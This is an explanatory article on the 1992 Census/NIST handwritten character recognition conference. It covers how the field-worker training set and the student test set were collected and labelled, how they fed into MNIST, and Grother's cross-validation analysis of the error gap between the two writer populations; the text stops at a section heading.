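# The 1992 Census character recognition conference: training on one group of writers, testing on another

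## What was the 1992 Census conference, and what was it meant to find out?

The First Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference was a test of computer programs that read hand-printed characters, followed by a two-day meeting in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in May 1992. The US Census Bureau commissioned it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for measurement standards, ran it. Companies, universities and public laboratories from North America and Europe took part. Each participant received a disc of character images for training a program and, about three weeks later, a second disc of images for the program to identify.

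The characters on the first disc came from forms filled in by Census field workers, and those on the second from forms filled in by high school students. In the official report, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) noted that programs trained only on the field workers' characters generally did worse on the test than programs trained on other or additional handwriting. Images from both groups later went into MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that became a standard exercise in machine learning.

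### Why the Census Bureau wanted machines that read

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into codes that a computer can store and count, by identifying each mark as a letter or a digit. Machine print is easier to recognize than handwriting because every 4 in a typeface has the same shape. People write their 4s in many ways, and one person's 4 can look like another's 9.

By 1990 the Census Bureau already had fast machines for reading answers that people marked by filling in circles with pencil. Bureau engineers had developed the device, called FOSDIC, with the National Bureau of Standards (NIST's name until 1988). It scanned microfilm of the questionnaires and detected which circles were filled in. The Bureau first used it in a decennial census in 1960 and last used it in one in 1990, according to *FOSDIC*, a page of the Bureau's official history. *Census Technology,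 Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020*, by the historians Ruggles and Magnuson, reports that in 1990 the Bureau used 21 of these machines to scan a billion pages in 100 days.

FOSDIC could detect pencil marks but could not read words, so when a form asked people to write out an answer, such as their occupation, a clerk had to read the handwriting and type it in. Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues (1994), in *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference*, gave growing workloads, rising labour costs and shrinking budgets as the motive for the research.

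For almost three decades, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote, Census Bureau staff had heard from vendors that machines would soon be able to read handwriting, and most of the claims did not hold up when examined closely. In the late 1980s, better recognition of machine print and faster microprocessors made the claims more believable, and the Bureau asked NIST's Image Recognition Group to help check them. A vendor's accuracy figure means little without knowing whose handwriting it was measured on, and figures from different samples cannot sensibly be compared. A common test would make them comparable.

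According to *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996), NIST began work in 1989 on methods for testing large OCR systems, with census and tax forms in mind, and published a first database of hand-print in 1990. It also built its own working prototype. After the 1990 census, NIST and the Census Bureau decided to open the test to outsiders.

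The Bureau eventually adopted the technology. Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998) reported that officials expected to need fewer part-time employees for keying. But Ruggles and Magnuson write that handwriting recognition in 2000 was much less reliable than the planners had hoped, and that clerks still had to key a high proportion of the forms.

### Three goals and one narrow task

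Jon Geist of NIST, who chaired the organising committee, set out three goals in the conference report:

1. to gauge the state of the art in reading hand-printed characters, with the particular problems of census data entry in view;
2. to learn what was limiting it;
3. to determine whether new databases of hand-printed characters, for training or for testing, could be expected to improve it, and if so what kind of database.

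The Call for Participation, sent out in February 1992, also promised entrants some influence over future databases, scoring methods and standards. Neither document lists a comparison between two groups of writers as an aim. That comparison came out of the results, although it clearly fit the third goal.

To read a real census form, a system has to handle the paper, identify the form, find each answer, cut the answer into characters, recognise each character, and then use context to correct mistakes. The organisers tested only recognition. They supplied segmented characters, which are images of single characters cut out of a form and shown without neighbours or other context. A clerk unsure whether a digit in a postal code is a 4 can look at the digits beside it or at other 4s on the page, but a program given only the image of that digit has to rely on its shape.

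Geist gave two reasons for this restriction. The organisers wanted a baseline for the single step before they tried harder combinations, and they wanted to check a recent opinion that recognising separate characters no longer limited the accuracy of hand-print OCR. Wilson and colleagues add that many people at the time thought the problem was essentially solved. According to the report's first page, the restriction means that the scores allow no valid comparison of the cost or performance of systems that process whole forms.

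The organisers accepted a second limitation. Programs entered in an open test differ in how they clean up an image, which features they measure, what rule they use to decide, and which examples they learned from. When one program beats another, the scores alone do not show which difference was responsible. A controlled experiment on variations of a single program would have separated these effects better, but Geist and the committee thought a broad comparison was more important. Their choice makes it harder to say how much of any program's error came from its training data.

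### Training, testing and the two rates

Most of the programs in the test learned from examples. These programs adjust their internal settings using a training set, a collection of examples with the correct answers attached. A test set is a separate collection whose answers the examiner holds back. Keeping the two sets apart lets the examiner measure generalisation, the ability to handle cases that did not occur in training. A program that stored every training image would make no mistakes on those images but might still misread new ones.

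The training disc, NIST Special Database 3 (SD3), held over 300,000 images. The test disc, NIST Test Data 1 (TD1), held about 85,000, which Geist and colleagues break down as roughly 60,000 digits, 12,000 capitals and 12,000 lower-case letters. A program had to return one answer for every test image. It also had to return either a confidence for each answer, which was a number between 0 and 1 estimating how reliable the answer was, or a list of the images it declined to classify.

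NIST computed two rates from these files. The rejection rate is the share of all the characters presented that the program declines. The error rate is the share of the accepted characters that it misreads:

error rate = misread characters among those accepted ÷ all characters accepted

The entry from AEG Electrocom, a German company, shows how rejecting digits affects the error rate. With no rejection, its error rate on digits was 3.43%, or about 34 mistakes in every 1,000. If the program rejects the 100 digits it is least confident about, it misreads 0.67% of the remaining 900, or about 6. The rejected 100 therefore include about 28 of the 34 mistakes, along with about 72 digits the program had read correctly. Rejecting another 100 lowers the error rate to 0.29%, or about 2 mistakes in 800. Rejecting more than that doesn't help, because the program is confident about the few mistakes that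 remain. At a rejection rate of 50%, the error rate is 0.32%.

Wilson and colleagues describe a system in which a person keys every character that the machine classifies with confidence below a chosen threshold, and the census office uses the machine's answers for the rest. Rejecting more characters makes the accepted answers more accurate, but the office must pay clerks to key more characters. Wilson and colleagues see no economic value in a system if a person must check every answer. An error rate given without a rejection rate means the program had to classify every image.

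### Who organised it and who entered

Eight people sat on the committee. Bob Hammond, Robert Creecy and Norman Larsen came from the Census Bureau, and Geist and Charles Wilson came from NIST. The other three were Jonathan Hull of the Center of Excellence for Document Analysis and Recognition, a research centre in Buffalo, Thomas Vogl of the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, and Christopher Burges of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who later helped make MNIST. AT&T, the Michigan institute and NIST also entered programs, so several organisers had colleagues among the competitors.

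The timetable was short:

| Date in 1992 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Deadline for applications |
| 23 March | Deadline for NIST to supply the training disc |
| 13 April | Deadline for NIST to supply the test disc |
| 27 April | Deadline for participants' answers |
| 27–28 May | Meeting in Gaithersburg |

Participants had only three weeks to train their programs on an unfamiliar collection, and they spent some of that time getting their software to read NIST's file formats. One request at the meeting was for a small practice set well in advance.

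Participants also had trouble returning their answers. The organisers had asked for them by e-mail, but some networks cut off messages at 100 or 300 kilobytes, so some participants had to split their results into as many as 190 files. NIST's computers went down on the weekend before the deadline. NIST accepted late and corrected submissions, and printed the late entries in a separate part of the report.

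The committee had planned for about fifteen participants, but 29 organisations applied and it accepted them all. Three of them (the companies HNC and Scan Optics, and the University of Massachusetts at Lowell) received the discs but returned no results. The other 26 included IBM, Kodak, Hughes Aircraft and the universities of Bologna and Pennsylvania. Geist later thought the committee had been right to accept everyone, because the organisers learned much more from 26 sets of results than they would have from fifteen.

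Wilkinson and colleagues report over 45 systems and 118 submissions. Their table of scores lists 47 systems, four of them late. They reached 118 by counting a system once for each kind of character it read (digits, capitals or lower-case letters), and many of those results came from close variants of the same program.

### The rules, and what they do to the scores

Participants could train on their own handwriting collections and use SD3, the NIST disc, only as a sample of the file format. Many trained on parts of SD3 anyway, though Geist suspected that their in-house databases might have served them better. Wilson and colleagues explain that some participants with larger or more general collections chose SD3 to remove the quality of the training data as a variable. Each participant could submit up to five sets of results, and the instructions allowed the same system to appear more than once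 with different training data. The published scores therefore include some programs trained only on the field workers' handwriting and others that were not, so blaming SD3 for a poor score requires checking what that particular program was trained on.

Participants also ran the test on their own premises, with no one from NIST or the Bureau watching. Geist acknowledged that they might be tempted to have a person correct the machine's answers and then advertise the score to customers or sponsors. Such cheating would lower the error rates on the students' characters, so it could make the test disc seem easier than it was but could hardly make it seem harder.

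NIST published every score with the system's name. Geist conceded that the Call for Participation had not made this plan clear enough. Anonymous or private scores would have reduced the incentive to cheat, but they would have prevented anyone at the meeting from asking why a particular program had done well or badly, and he saw little point in a meeting without that discussion.

The two agencies recommended only that buyers test any system thoroughly on their own data in a realistic setting. This partly reflects the usual caution of public bodies about endorsing products. The report's summary gives a more specific reason, that discussions about the two discs suggested systems might perform differently after only slight changes in the source of the characters.

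Researchers now call such a change distribution shift, a difference between the population that supplied the training examples and the one on which a system is tested or used. Wilson and colleagues later warned that a complex system can produce unexpectedly many errors or rejections if its training sample does not represent the real application. Setting the confidence threshold also requires a representative sample, because a threshold that suits one group of writers may let through too many errors for another.

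Distribution shift is easy to confuse with the difficulty of reading a new person's handwriting. People repeat their own habits, so a program that has seen forty digits from one person can read that person's next digit more easily. A writer-disjoint split removes this advantage by ensuring that no writer appears in both the training set and the test set. Training on most of the field workers and testing on the rest would be such a split, and the error rate would show how well the program reads new people of the same kind. The 1992 discs were also writer-disjoint, but their writers came from two different populations, field workers and students. A program trained on SD3 and tested on TD1 therefore faced both new individuals and a new population, and its error rate on TD1 does not show how much each contributed.

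## Who wrote the digits, and how did they become two datasets?

The field workers and the students filled in versions of the same one-page form. *NIST Scoring Package User's Guide* (Garris and Janet, 1992) counts 33 boxes. Twenty-eight are for numbers and have room for 130 digits in all. One box is for the lower-case alphabet, another for the capitals, and a larger one for the first sentence of the Preamble to the US Constitution. A line at the top has spaces for the writer's name, the date and the place; NIST covered the names on page images it published. The conference used only the digits and the two alphabets, so a complete form could supply 130 + 26 + 26 = 182 characters.

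The writers copied strings of characters supplied on the form. Text at the top of the page explained that the sample was for testing how well computers recognise hand-printed numbers and letters. The Census employees also had instructions to keep the characters from touching one another or the sides of the box, according to *Data Sets for OCR and Document Image Understanding Research* (Guyon, Haralick and colleagues, 1997). The same survey describes a collection from the research centre in Buffalo, taken from envelopes passing through a post office. Unlike both groups in the NIST sets, those writers did not know that anyone would study their handwriting.

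### Field workers and students

The field workers were permanent Census Bureau employees spread across the United States. Wilkinson and colleagues write in the conference report that 2,100 of 3,400 such workers filled in the form and returned it as part of the 1990 census programme. The other 500 writers were maths and science students at a high school, who did it as a short exercise during class. Nearly four in ten field workers never returned the form, whereas the students had little choice, and Geist thought this difference in motivation might explain part of the gap in the scores.

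In *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, Grother (1993) calls the two populations "socially distinct". He describes the students as more diverse and cosmopolitan, noting that the European seven, with a bar across its stem, is far more common in their set. Guyon and colleagues found the students' characters more variable in quality and "on the whole more sloppy". This is a general impression rather than a measurement, although Jonathan Hull, who co-wrote the survey, had sat on the conference committee.

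### From boxes to separate images

NIST had the forms as black-and-white scans at 300 dots per inch, with no shades of grey. One program found each box on the page, and another, called a segmenter, cut the contents of the box into single characters.

NIST used a histogram segmenter on the field workers' forms. Such a program typically counts the black pixels in each column of the image and cuts where it finds few or none. It cannot separate two characters that touch, and it may split a character with a vertical gap, such as a 4 whose two strokes do not meet. *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) reports that the segmenter cut 11.2% of the characters wrongly. It extracted no capitals from the forms of twenty of the 500 field workers in the sample Grother studied.

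The students' forms went through a newer segmenter, which lost fewer characters. The table compares the number of characters that NIST could have obtained from complete forms with the number that reached the discs. The SD3 counts come from Garris and Janet, and the TD1 counts come from Grother.

| | SD3 (field workers) | TD1 (students) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 2,100 | 500 |
| Characters on complete forms | 382,200 | 91,000 |
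| Digits on the disc | 223,125 | 58,646 |
| Capitals on the disc | 44,951 | 11,941 |
| Lower-case letters on the disc | 45,313 | 12,000 |
| All characters on the disc | 313,389 | 82,587 |
| Share of the possible total | 82% | 91% |

SD3 is therefore missing almost one in five of the characters on its writers' forms, while TD1 is missing fewer than one in ten. If the older segmenter failed most often on badly written characters, the characters in SD3 may be neater on average than those on the forms.

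The two discs also differed in the order of the images. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reproduces a 1994 passage in which Bottou and colleagues wrote that the characters were grouped by writer on the training disc but scrambled on the test disc. A program working on the test therefore could not simply compare a doubtful 4 with the neighbouring images to see how the same person wrote other digits.

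### Labelling the field workers' characters

Each image needed a label recording the character it shows. If a label in the test set is wrong, a correct answer can be counted as an error.

For SD3, NIST took the first version of each label from the string the writer was supposed to copy. The first image cut from a box got the first character of the string, the second got the second character, and so on. This works only if the segmenter cuts in the right places. Suppose the string is 40719 and the segmenter splits the 4 into two pieces. The first piece gets the label 4, the second piece gets 0, the real 0 gets 7, and the labels stay wrong to the end of the box.

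One laboratory worker then went through the images one at a time. The screen showed each image with its proposed label, and the worker could keep the label, change it, or discard the image if it showed none of the permitted characters. The job took about six months, at a rate of roughly 2,400 accepted images per working day. Wilkinson and colleagues call the process slow and tedious.

NIST had no recognition program of its own when it made SD3, but it had one by the time it needed the test set. Garris and Janet say that the program could process 2,100 forms, containing 273,000 digits, in about four hours, but that a technician needed six months to inspect the output of one such session by eye. Using the program would therefore save little time unless people could check its answers faster.

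### Labelling the students' characters

The recogniser's labels were only about 90% correct, which was far too poor for marking other people's programs. Michael Garris of NIST designed a procedure in which the recogniser made the first guess and people checked every image. It worked as follows:

1. The recogniser cut up the boxes, gave each image a label, and either accepted or rejected its own answer.
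2. NIST moved all the accepted images into a group for checking and all the rejected ones into a group for correction, so that a person would look at both.
3. In the checking pass, a person saw up to 1,024 images with the same label on one screen, for example a screen of supposed fours. The person marked any that did not belong, and these went to the correction group. The rest entered the finished set, and no later step could take them out.
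4. In the correcting pass, a person looked at images one at a time, in sessions of up to 200. The person could confirm the label, choose another, or discard the image permanently. Images with a confirmed or new label went back for checking.
5. After repeating these passes, NIST ran a last round of checking, which it called the sanity pass. Any image that still needed correction after this round left the set.

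The last step was necessary because the people doing the work did not always agree. One person might relabel a 4 as a 9, a second might reject it when it appeared on a screen of nines, and the image could go back and forth indefinitely. The final checker settled such cases in the sanity pass.

Checking was quick because a person can spot an obvious 7 among a thousand fours without studying each image. But this arrangement also makes less obvious mistakes harder to see. If the recogniser labels a badly written 9 as a 4, the checker sees it among fours and may accept the label, even if they would have called the same shape a 9 had it been alone on the screen. Wilkinson and colleagues call this context bias. They considered it partly useful because it helped people work quickly, but they expected that it had affected some of the labels in TD1.

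The worker who labelled SD3 saw each image with the character from the form's string, which could introduce a different bias. A shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 would tend to keep the label of the digit the writer had meant to copy. In TD1 it would tend to keep the recogniser's guess. Guyon and colleagues write that NIST used the same collection process for both sets, which is true of the forms but not of the labelling.

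### Characters with more than one reading

The image alone doesn't settle some of these disagreements. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguished two causes, which they called writer ambiguity and reader ambiguity.

Writer ambiguity occurs when two people write the same shape but intend different characters. Two shapes count as the same if shifting, rotating or slanting one produces the other. For example, one person's 4 might match another person's 9. A program that receives only the images has no basis for telling them apart, so it will get at least one wrong unless it is lucky.

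Whether a shape is ambiguous depends on who is writing. A shape that is ambiguous in one group remains ambiguous when more writers join, because the original images are still there. New writers can also add ambiguities, since a shape that always means 1 in one group may mean 7 in another. A varied group can therefore be harder to read even if each person writes consistently.

Reader ambiguity exists when people give different labels to the same image. In one form, caused by context bias, a person's label for an image changes with the images around it. In the other, which Wilkinson and colleagues call subjective ambiguity, two people disagree about an image seen on its own.

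NIST could not rely on the string on the form to tell what a writer had intended, because people sometimes swap characters when they copy and sometimes write a wrong or unclear one on purpose. Someone had to look at the image and decide, and the decision could depend on the person and the screen.

To show how far ambiguity can go, Wilkinson and colleagues drew four shapes that between them can stand for all ten digits:

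| Shape | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| A | 1 or 7 |
| B | 0, 2, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3 or 5 |
| D | 4 or 9 |

If a test consisted entirely of these shapes, and writers meant each of the ten digits equally often, a program could do no better than choose one reading for each shape. It would get four of the ten digits right and six wrong, an error rate of 60%, however good its training.

Real test sets are nowhere near this bad, but the same reasoning gives a lower limit on the error rate for any set. For each image *i* and each digit *j*, Wilkinson and colleagues define *p(i, j)* as the probability, over a given set of writers and readers, that the image represents that digit. The ten probabilities for one image add up to 1. An ideal program chooses the digit with the highest probability, and it is wrong whenever the correct label is one of the others. If it has to answer every time, then:

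lowest possible error rate = average over all images of (1 − highest *p(i, j)* for that image)

If 98 of every 100 images have only one possible reading and the other two are equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, even an ideal program will misread one image in 100 on average. A set with more ambiguous images has a higher minimum error rate, so a program's error rate can rise from one set to another partly because of ambiguity that better training would not remove.

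A program's confidence should match the same probabilities. For an image that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the ideal confidence is 0.5. A program that reports its confidence this way will reject the most doubtful images first.

Wilkinson and colleagues thought that most hand-printed characters have only one reasonable reading, and that most of the rest have two. TD1 also contains some images that can't be read as digits. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted to keep all but the most absurd of the ambiguous characters, because such characters turn up in real handwriting and a good program should recognise them as doubtful. NIST never tested how many there were. A computer could have searched for writer ambiguity, but measuring reader ambiguity would have required many people to label the same images under different conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that an accuracy figure for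 separate characters means nothing unless you also know how well people do on the same images.

### Names and counts in later papers

NIST's names for these collections are easy to confuse, and some of the best-known papers about MNIST use them wrongly. NIST Special Database 1 (SD1), released in 1990, consists of the full-page forms from the 2,100 field workers. SD3 contains the characters that NIST cut from those forms. TD1 contains the students' characters, and NIST later released it as SD7, with the labels on a separate floppy disk because it was meant for testing. In 1995 both sets of characters became part of SD19, which NIST says supersedes them.

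The makers of MNIST called the training set "SD-3" and the test set "SD-1". The first name is correct, but Yadav and Bottou point out that the second should be TD1. The mistake may have been a slip, since the two names differ by one letter. It can mislead anyone who looks up Special Database 1 in NIST's catalogue, which contains the field workers' handwriting, whereas "SD-1" in a paper about MNIST refers to the students' handwriting.

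The reported number of field workers also varies. The NIST documents from 1992 agree on 2,100, but Yadav and Bottou give 2,000. Their own numbering of the writers supports the higher figure, because the students are numbers 2100 to 2599, which leaves 2,100 numbers, from 0 to 2099, for the field workers. The 2,000 is probably rounded.

Rounding explains most of the different totals for the test set as well. The set has 82,587 characters, which NIST's documents give as about 83,000 or about 85,000. The abstract of the labelling report is harder to explain, since it gives 58,000 digits and only 10,000 capital and lower-case letters. There were almost 24,000 letters, so the figure may mean 10,000 of each kind.

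Bottou and colleagues gave the number of test digits as 58,527 in 1994, and later papers repeated the figure, but the set contains 58,646. The difference of 119 could mean that the makers of MNIST had an incomplete copy. Yadav and Bottou checked this by applying the published recipe for the MNIST training set to the full NIST data. Their first result had one more zero and one fewer eight than the real MNIST training set, and the same number of every other digit. They thought such a close match was implausible if 119 digits had been missing, which suggests that the 1994 figure was a reporting error.

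## How much harder were the students' digits, and for whom?

Most participants told NIST that the students' characters looked different from the field workers' and were harder to recognise. One suggested a cross-validation study, which gets several measurements from one collection by repeatedly training on most of it and testing on the rest. Patrick Grother, who had represented NIST's own recognition system at the conference, ran the study soon afterwards. It appeared as a chapter of the conference report in August 1992 and as a separate report the following January.

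How much harder the students' digits were depends on whose handwriting the program had learned from. After training on field workers' digits, Grother's program misread 1.7% of other field workers' digits and 6.8% of the students'. After training on students' digits, it did about equally well on both groups.

### Ten blocks of fifty writers

To compare equal numbers of people, Grother took the first 500 of the 2,100 writers in SD3 and all 500 students in TD1. This gave him 53,449 digits from field workers and 58,646 from students. He divided each group into ten blocks of 50 writers, so that no one's handwriting appeared in both training and testing.

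For the tests within a group, he proceeded as follows:

1. He set one block of 50 writers aside.
2. He trained the program on the digits of the other 450.
3. He tested it on the 50 and recorded the error rate, with no digit rejected.
4. He repeated this until each block had served once as the test, and averaged the ten error rates.

To test across groups, he trained the program on one fixed set of 450 field workers and tested it on each of the ten blocks of students. Then he did the reverse. All four comparisons therefore had 450 training writers and ten test blocks of 50 writers. The students supplied about 10% more digits, a small advantage.

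Grother wanted to learn about the data rather than about any one program. Using the same program throughout avoids one difficulty with the conference scores, which came from entries that differed in many ways at once. But a different program could have produced a larger or smaller gap.

### How the program read a digit

The program treated each 32 × 32 pixel image as a list of 1,024 numbers, each +1 or −1 depending on whether the pixel was black or white. It then reduced the list to 48 numbers using the Karhunen-Loève (KL) transform, also known as principal component analysis.

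The transform takes advantage of the fact that pixels tend to change together. When a digit leans further to the right, for example, some pixels near the top right turn black while others near the top left turn white. The transform finds patterns of this kind in a set of images, and it describes each image by how strongly each pattern is present. In a set of *P* images, the calculation has four steps:

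1. Average the images and subtract the average from each one.
2. Put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix *U*, and calculate the covariance matrix *R* = (1/*P*)*UU*ᵀ. Each entry in *R* measures how far two pixels vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of *R*, which are the patterns *ψ* that satisfy *Rψ* = *λψ*. The number *λ*, called the eigenvalue, is the amount of variance in the images along that pattern.
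4. Sort the patterns by eigenvalue and keep the top 48. For an image *u* with the average subtracted, the *j*th feature is *v*ⱼ = *ψ*ⱼᵀ*u*.

Forty-eight features were enough for the field workers' digits. In *Comparison of Handprinted Digit Classifiers*, Grother and Candela (1993) trained the same kind of program on digits from 250 field workers and tested it on digits from another 250, but didn't test it on the students' digits. It misread 21.9% of the field workers' digits with four features, 3.3% with sixteen and 2.6% with 32, and adding more made almost no difference.

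To classify the 48 numbers, Grother used a probabilistic neural network. Despite its name, this program does not go through a training phase. It stores every training example and lets them all vote on a new image, with the most similar examples counting most. If *t*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th feature of stored example *i*, then:

distance to example *i*: *d*ᵢ = sum over the 48 features of (*v*ⱼ − *t*ᵢⱼ)²

weight of its vote: *g*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ / 2*σ*²)

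score for digit *k*: *P*ₖ = sum of *g*ᵢ over all stored examples of digit *k*

The program answers with the digit that has the highest score. Dividing that score by the sum of all ten gives an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The constant *σ* controls how quickly a vote loses weight with distance. If it is very small, the answer depends almost entirely on the nearest example, and if it is very large, the program picks whichever digit is most common among its stored examples. Grother used 3.0 for digits, so 2*σ*² is 18. A stored 4 at distance 18 has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, and a stored 9 at distance 54 has a weight of exp(−3), or 0.05, so one such 4 outweighs seven such 9s.

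This method suits a comparison between groups with different writing habits. Most neural networks condense their training examples into a limited number of adjustable weights, and a rare shape, such as a crossed seven in SD3, has little influence on those weights. A program that stores its examples can recognise a crossed seven from even a few similar ones. If it still does badly on the students' digits, it probably has few close matches stored.

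### Four error rates for digits

The table gives the average error rate over ten test blocks. The figure after each ± sign is the standard deviation across the blocks.

| | Tested on SD3 (field workers) | Tested on TD1 (students) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SD3 | 1.7% ± 0.3 | 6.8% ± 0.4 |
| Trained on TD1 | 3.5% ± 0.3 | 3.8% ± 0.5 |

In the top row, the error rate is four times as high on the students' digits as on the field workers'. In the bottom row, the two rates are nearly equal. Grother checked both differences with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. The result was 28.5 for the program trained on field workers, far too large to attribute to chance. For the program trained on students it was 1.4, which would turn up by chance about one time in five. Grother writes that the t-tests ruled out chance in every case, but the 1.4 in his table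 does not rule it out for the bottom row.

The standard deviations measure how much the error rate varies with the people tested, but not with the people used for training. In the tests across groups, the training data always came from the same 450 people, and another 450 might have given somewhat different results. This is unlikely to matter for a gap as wide as the one in the top row.

*Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), which uses NIST's data, describes the students' samples as a challenging test from a new population. Grother's figures support this description for a program trained only on field workers' handwriting. But for a program trained on other students' handwriting, the test set is about as easy as the field workers' digits.

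### Dividing the gap

The 5.1-point rise in the top row has two parts. The students' digits may be harder to read even for a program trained on students, and a program trained on other writers has a further disadvantage. We can separate the two by looking at the error rate for training and testing on students.

The first part is a difference in intrinsic difficulty, which is the error rate on a group when the program has learned from other members of that group. It is 1.7% for the field workers and 3.8% for the students. The second part is the mismatch cost, the extra error that comes from training on the other group. Grother did not divide the rise in this way, but the calculation needs only subtraction from his table:

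total rise: 6.8 − 1.7 = 5.1 points

difference in intrinsic difficulty: 3.8 − 1.7 = 2.1 points

mismatch cost on the students' digits: 6.8 − 3.8 = 3.0 points

A program trained on field workers' digits would make about 68 mistakes on 1,000 students' digits. Training on other students' digits would remove 30 of those mistakes, leaving 38. That is still 21 more than a program trained on field workers' digits would make on 1,000 digits written by field workers.

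The greater intrinsic difficulty of the students' digits raised the error rate from 1.7% to 3.8%, which is 2.1 percentage points or a factor of about 2.2. The mismatch between training and test writers raised it further, from 3.8% to 6.8%, which is 3.0 points or a factor of about 1.8. Both effects were substantial, but the mismatch had the larger effect in percentage points and the smaller one proportionally, so these figures don't establish that either was more important.

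Intrinsic difficulty also isn't a fixed property of a set of images. Grother and Candela obtained an error rate of 2.6% on field workers' digits with 7,480 training examples. The cross-validation study used about 48,000 examples from the same population and got 1.7%. The larger number of examples presumably explains part of the difference, so the students' 3.8% might also fall with even more examples. A varied group probably needs more examples than a uniform one to reach the same error rate.

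The choice of 48 features may also have put the students at a disadvantage. Capturing 75% of the variance takes 43 features for the field workers' digits and 70 for the students', so stopping at 48 discarded more information about the students' digits. Grother warned that using many more features might bring the two intrinsic error rates together. Grother and Candela found that extra features hardly helped, but that result comes from SD3 alone and so doesn't rule this out. Some of the 2.1 points may therefore come from limiting the program to 48 features rather than from the digits themselves.

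For these reasons Grother attached no importance to the absolute error rates, and he added that he had not particularly optimised the program. NIST's late entry in the conference used the same kind of program and misread 4.97% of the students' digits, well below the 6.8% in his table.

### Other programs and a human reader

Wilkinson and colleagues report that every conference participant who trained on SD3 thought a better training set would have lowered the error rate on TD1. Kodak entered the same system twice, trained once on SD3 alone and once on SD3 plus some crossed sevens. The extra sevens reduced the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%. AEG's official entry, trained on SD3, had an error rate of 3.4%. When AEG ran the test again after the conference with its own collection of handwriting, the rate fell to 2.9%.

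Both changes are in the same direction as Grother's result, but they are much smaller than his 3.0 points and do not measure the same thing. Kodak corrected one known gap in the training data, and AEG's collection did not come from the students, so both programs may still have made some extra errors because their training data did not match the students' writing. These systems also made fewer mistakes already, which left less room for improvement. The 3.0 points are best taken as the effect of the mismatch on one fairly simple program.

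Wilkinson and colleagues also had a person classify the first 10,000 digits of TD1, at about two digits a second, without seeing NIST's labels. The person disagreed with the labels on 1.57% of the digits. That is less than half of the 3.8% that Grother's program got wrong after training on students, so most of the program's mistakes were on digits that a person could read. The exercise did not include SD3, so it can't show whether people also found the students' digits harder than the field workers'.

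### Did the students' digits include everything in the field workers'?

Grother concluded that TD1 is a "superset" of SD3. He meant that the students' digits include examples similar enough to the field workers' digits to identify them, but also some with no close match among the field workers' digits. His main evidence was that a program trained on students did equally well on both groups.

A program can misread two groups' digits equally often even if its training set covers one group poorly, because that group's digits may be easier. Here the field workers' digits are easier. A program trained on a good selection of them should misread about 1.7%, as the program trained on field workers did. Training on students instead raises the error rate to 3.5%, so the mismatch adds 1.8 points. The students' set had more digits than the field workers' set, so an overall shortage of examples can't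 explain the doubling.

A weaker version of the superset idea is compatible with this objection. The students' digits could include every style that the field workers use and still be worse for training a program to read the field workers' digits, because fewer people might use each style. A field worker's 7 would then have some close matches among the students' stored digits, but fewer than it would have among other field workers' digits. Some of the students' digits might also count as votes for the wrong answer, as when a student's 1 looks like a field worker's 7.

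Training a program on both groups together would test the idea. If the students' digits already covered the field workers' styles, adding field workers' digits to the training set should make little difference to the error rate on other field workers. Grother compared only the two separate training sets, so we can't tell from his figures whether the idea is right.

Grother's four error rates do support his more modest statement that TD1, the students' digits, is the more general training set. When the program read the group it had not learned from, its error rate was 3.5% after training on students and 6.8% after training on field workers. If a census office expects a mixture of both kinds of handwriting, the four rates imply that training on field workers gives fewer errors only when people like them write more than about 62% of the digits.

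### Capitals and lower-case letters

Grother repeated the study with letters. Twenty field workers had no capitals in SD3 and ten had no lower-case letters, so he used slightly smaller blocks for that set. The table gives the error rates.

| Trained on | Tested on | Capitals | Lower-case letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | SD3 | 14.2% | 19.6% |
| SD3 | TD1 | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| TD1 | SD3 | 19.3% | 25.9% |
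| TD1 | TD1 | 16.5% | 19.2% |

The rates are much higher than for digits. There are 26 possible answers instead of ten, and each writer supplied at most one capital and one lowercase example of each letter. The program therefore had roughly 400 stored examples of each capital, compared with about 5,000 of each digit.

With letters, the program did better on each group after training on that group than after training on the other, in all four comparisons. Grother inferred that each group's letters include some shapes that a program can learn only from that group. In the August 1992 version of his text, he wrote that the error rates for capitals are lower across groups than within them, but his own table shows the reverse. He corrected "lower" to "higher" in January.

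The same subtraction that divided the gap for digits gives these results, in percentage points:

| | Digits | Capitals | Lower-case letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from SD3 to TD1 after training on SD3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Part from intrinsic difficulty | 2.1 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| Part from mismatch (cost on TD1) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Mismatch cost on SD3 after training on TD1 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

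For lower-case letters, the students' handwriting was no harder once the program had learned from other students, so the mismatch between training and test writers accounts for the whole rise in errors. The mismatch did more harm in the other direction, where a program trained on students lost 6.3 points on the field workers' letters. The rise in errors in the conference's direction of testing, from field workers to students, could be mistaken for evidence that the students wrote less legibly. Testing in the other direction produces an even larger rise, from 19.2% on the students' own letters to 25.9% on the field workers'.

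It is less clear whether the students' capitals were harder. The gap in intrinsic difficulty is 2.3 points, slightly more than the gap for digits, and applying Grother's t-test formula to the two within-group rates gives about 3.7, which is hard to attribute to chance. Wilkinson and colleagues, however, summarise the study by saying that the students' digits were significantly harder but that their letters, including capitals, were only different. The proportional difference for capitals is small. The students' capitals produced about 16% more errors than the field workers' capitals, while their digits produced more than twice as many errors as the field workers' digits.

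The results for letters also made Grother less confident that differences between the writers explained the result for digits.

### Measuring the images without a classifier

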